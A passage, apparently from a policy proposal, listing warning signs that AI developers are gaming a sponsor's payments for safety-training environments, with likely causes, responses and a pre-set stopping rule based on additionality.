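|---|---|---|
| Similar environments sell well without a top-up | The market now pays for the skill | Stop accepting new task sets for it |
| Purchases fall after rumours of a commitment | Developers are waiting | Count training from an earlier date |
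| Claims cluster just above the delivery minimum | Developers are training only to qualify | Check their computing costs and lower the payment |
| New tasks closely match older ones | Builders or developers are relabelling | Compare them with the sealed inventory |
| Use of unpaid environments falls when payments begin | Developers are substituting | Reduce the estimate of additionality |
| Sponsored training rises but total safety training doesn't | The sponsor's tasks are displacing in-house work | Deduct the replaced tasks |
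| Models outside the scheme improve just as quickly | Developers are training on the skill anyway | Measure the baseline again |

Each sign has innocent explanations. Claims might cluster at the minimum because that is about the right amount of training, and a model outside the scheme might improve because its developer copied a good idea from a sponsored environment. The sponsor should look for two or three signs together and give the developer a chance to respond.

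The sponsor should also decide before launch what would make it stop. For example, it could close a skill to new task sets if the best estimate of additionality for that skill were below 25% after 18 months.
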